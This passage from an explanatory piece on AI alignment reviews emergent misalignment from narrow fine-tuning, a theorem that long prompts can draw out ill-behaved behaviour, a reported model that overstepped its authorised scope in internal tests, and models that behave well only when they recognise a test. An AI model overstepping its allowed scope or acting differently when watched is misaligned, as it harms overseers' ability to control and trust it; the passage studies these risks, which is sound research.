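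| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Task learned at last checkpoint without a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion) | 3.06 | 4.42 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 97% and 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671 billion) | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 | 99% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 | 100% |

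In five of the seven cases with a significant gap, a developer could have avoided the gap by stopping training early and still kept at least 90% of the new skill. OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide checkpoints, so for GPT-4o the researchers instead reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to 3% of its default. The gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

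These results make emergent misalignment look much more manageable, but finding no significant gap is weak evidence of safety. Gaps of 0.99 and 1.34 points were not significant in the table, although gaps of about the same size were for Qwen3-235B. A checkpoint labelled safe could therefore still have a gap of about a point. When Schreiber and Goldstein used adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained version, but the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its copy trained on secure code.

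Early stopping also depends on the task being different from the harm. All 12 models became misaligned on the same benchmark when trained on reckless medical advice, on average after 39% of the training progress, and no checkpoint kept 90% of the skill without becoming misaligned. That is understandable, because dangerous medical advice is already close to what the benchmark measures. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss.

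Insecure code had an effect with both seeds only in models above 200 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that the two largest effects may account for the overall correlation with size. Other data can affect small models too. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 1,500 examples of racial stereotyping about photographs of faces. They asked it unrelated questions and recorded the worst score from three answers to each, on a scale where 100 is most misaligned. The average was 41 for questions in text and 71 for questions about images, so testing only with text would have underestimated the misalignment.

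### What a long prompt can do

A model can also change its behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's distribution over text as a mixture of two components:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

P₋ is the ill-behaved component, P₊ is the well-behaved one, and α is the weight of P₋ before the model has read anything. A prompt s is evidence about which component is producing the text. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the ill-behaved component after the prompt are

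α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s).

Suppose α is one in a million and each observation in the prompt is twice as likely under P₋ as under P₊. Each observation then doubles the odds in favour of P₋. After 20 observations, the odds have grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so they are about even. After 30, they are above 1,000 to 1.

The theorem generalises this calculation. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1, and the theorem assumes that the average score under P₋ is at most a negative number γ. It also assumes that the next sentence from P₋ provides on average at least a fixed amount of evidence, β, measured as the log-likelihood ratio, however long the text already is. Then, for any positive α, some prompt brings the model's average score arbitrarily close to γ, or below it.

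The prompt needs a length of roughly ln(1/α)/β, so making bad behaviour much rarer protects the model only slightly more. If α is cut by another factor of 1,000, the prompt has to double the odds of bad behaviour about ten more times. A system prompt that lowers the starting odds has the same limited effect, under an extra assumption about how much the evidence varies.

Training could even make the ill-behaved component easier to bring out. If α is one in a thousand and each observation multiplies the odds by 1.41, reaching even odds takes about 20 observations. If training cuts α to one in a million but makes the components distinct enough that each observation doubles the odds, it still takes about 20. Wolf and colleagues found preliminary signs that training on human feedback does make undesired behaviour more distinct.

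Ordinary tests would probably miss the problem, since the 3/n bound covers only prompts like those in the test.

The theorem's weak point is its mixture assumption. Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two parts, but the theorem needs an ill-behaved part that has a fixed starting weight and stays distinct from the other part however long the text becomes. For example, a model might write each sentence independently of the earlier text and make one sentence in a million harmful. Every harmful sentence then has a positive probability, but no prompt can raise it. A run of n harmful sentences has probability 10⁻⁶ⁿ, which shrinks too fast for any persistent ill-behaved part to have a fixed weight.

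Unlike this model, real language models respond to context. But safety training might teach a model to become more cautious as signs of bad intent build up, and then further evidence would stop raising the odds. A model's input also has a maximum length, which limits the number of observations. If each observation raised the odds by only 0.1%, going from one in a million to even odds would take about 13,800 observations.

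Wolf and colleagues tested their assumptions on models from the LLaMA family. The models' internal representations of well-behaved and ill-behaved text formed separate clusters, and longer prompts moved the models towards ill-behaved distributions. This supports the theory for models available in 2023, but newer models would need to be tested to see whether they fit the assumptions. The theorem also applies only to the model itself, not to a separate program that blocks actions the model proposes.

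### From tests to real tasks

A model may also behave differently in a new setting. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Even at a leading developer, training had not reliably produced the property illustrated by the earlier example of deleting files in one folder.

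People who favour training and testing can reply that the process worked, because testing caught the fault before release. This is a strong reply, because no verifier can yet check for overstepping in general. But we can't tell from one caught fault how many others testers miss, and a model can act outside its authorised scope during testing.

A passed test is weaker evidence if the model would have acted differently without a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can cause this difference. Anthropic found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice in over a third of the audit transcripts for each of two recent Claude models, as cheema noted.

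Suppose one model in ten is faulty and tends to overstep. A test catches 80% of faulty models if they don't recognise it, and a sound model passes 99% of the time. After a pass, the probability that the model is faulty drops from 10% to 2.2%. Now suppose faulty models recognise the test half the time and then behave well. They pass 60% of the time, and a pass reduces the probability only to 6.3%. If they recognise it 90% of the time, the probability after a pass is 9.4%, so the test gives almost no reassurance.

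A failed test is still more informative than a passed one. If the model never recognises that it is being tested, a failure raises the probability of a fault to 90%. If it recognises the test half the time, a failure still raises the probability to 82%. A failure can also mislead, because a model that believes nothing in a test is real may take risks that it would avoid in use. OpenAI's results are nonetheless good evidence of a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra, but they provide much less reassurance about models that passed similar tests.
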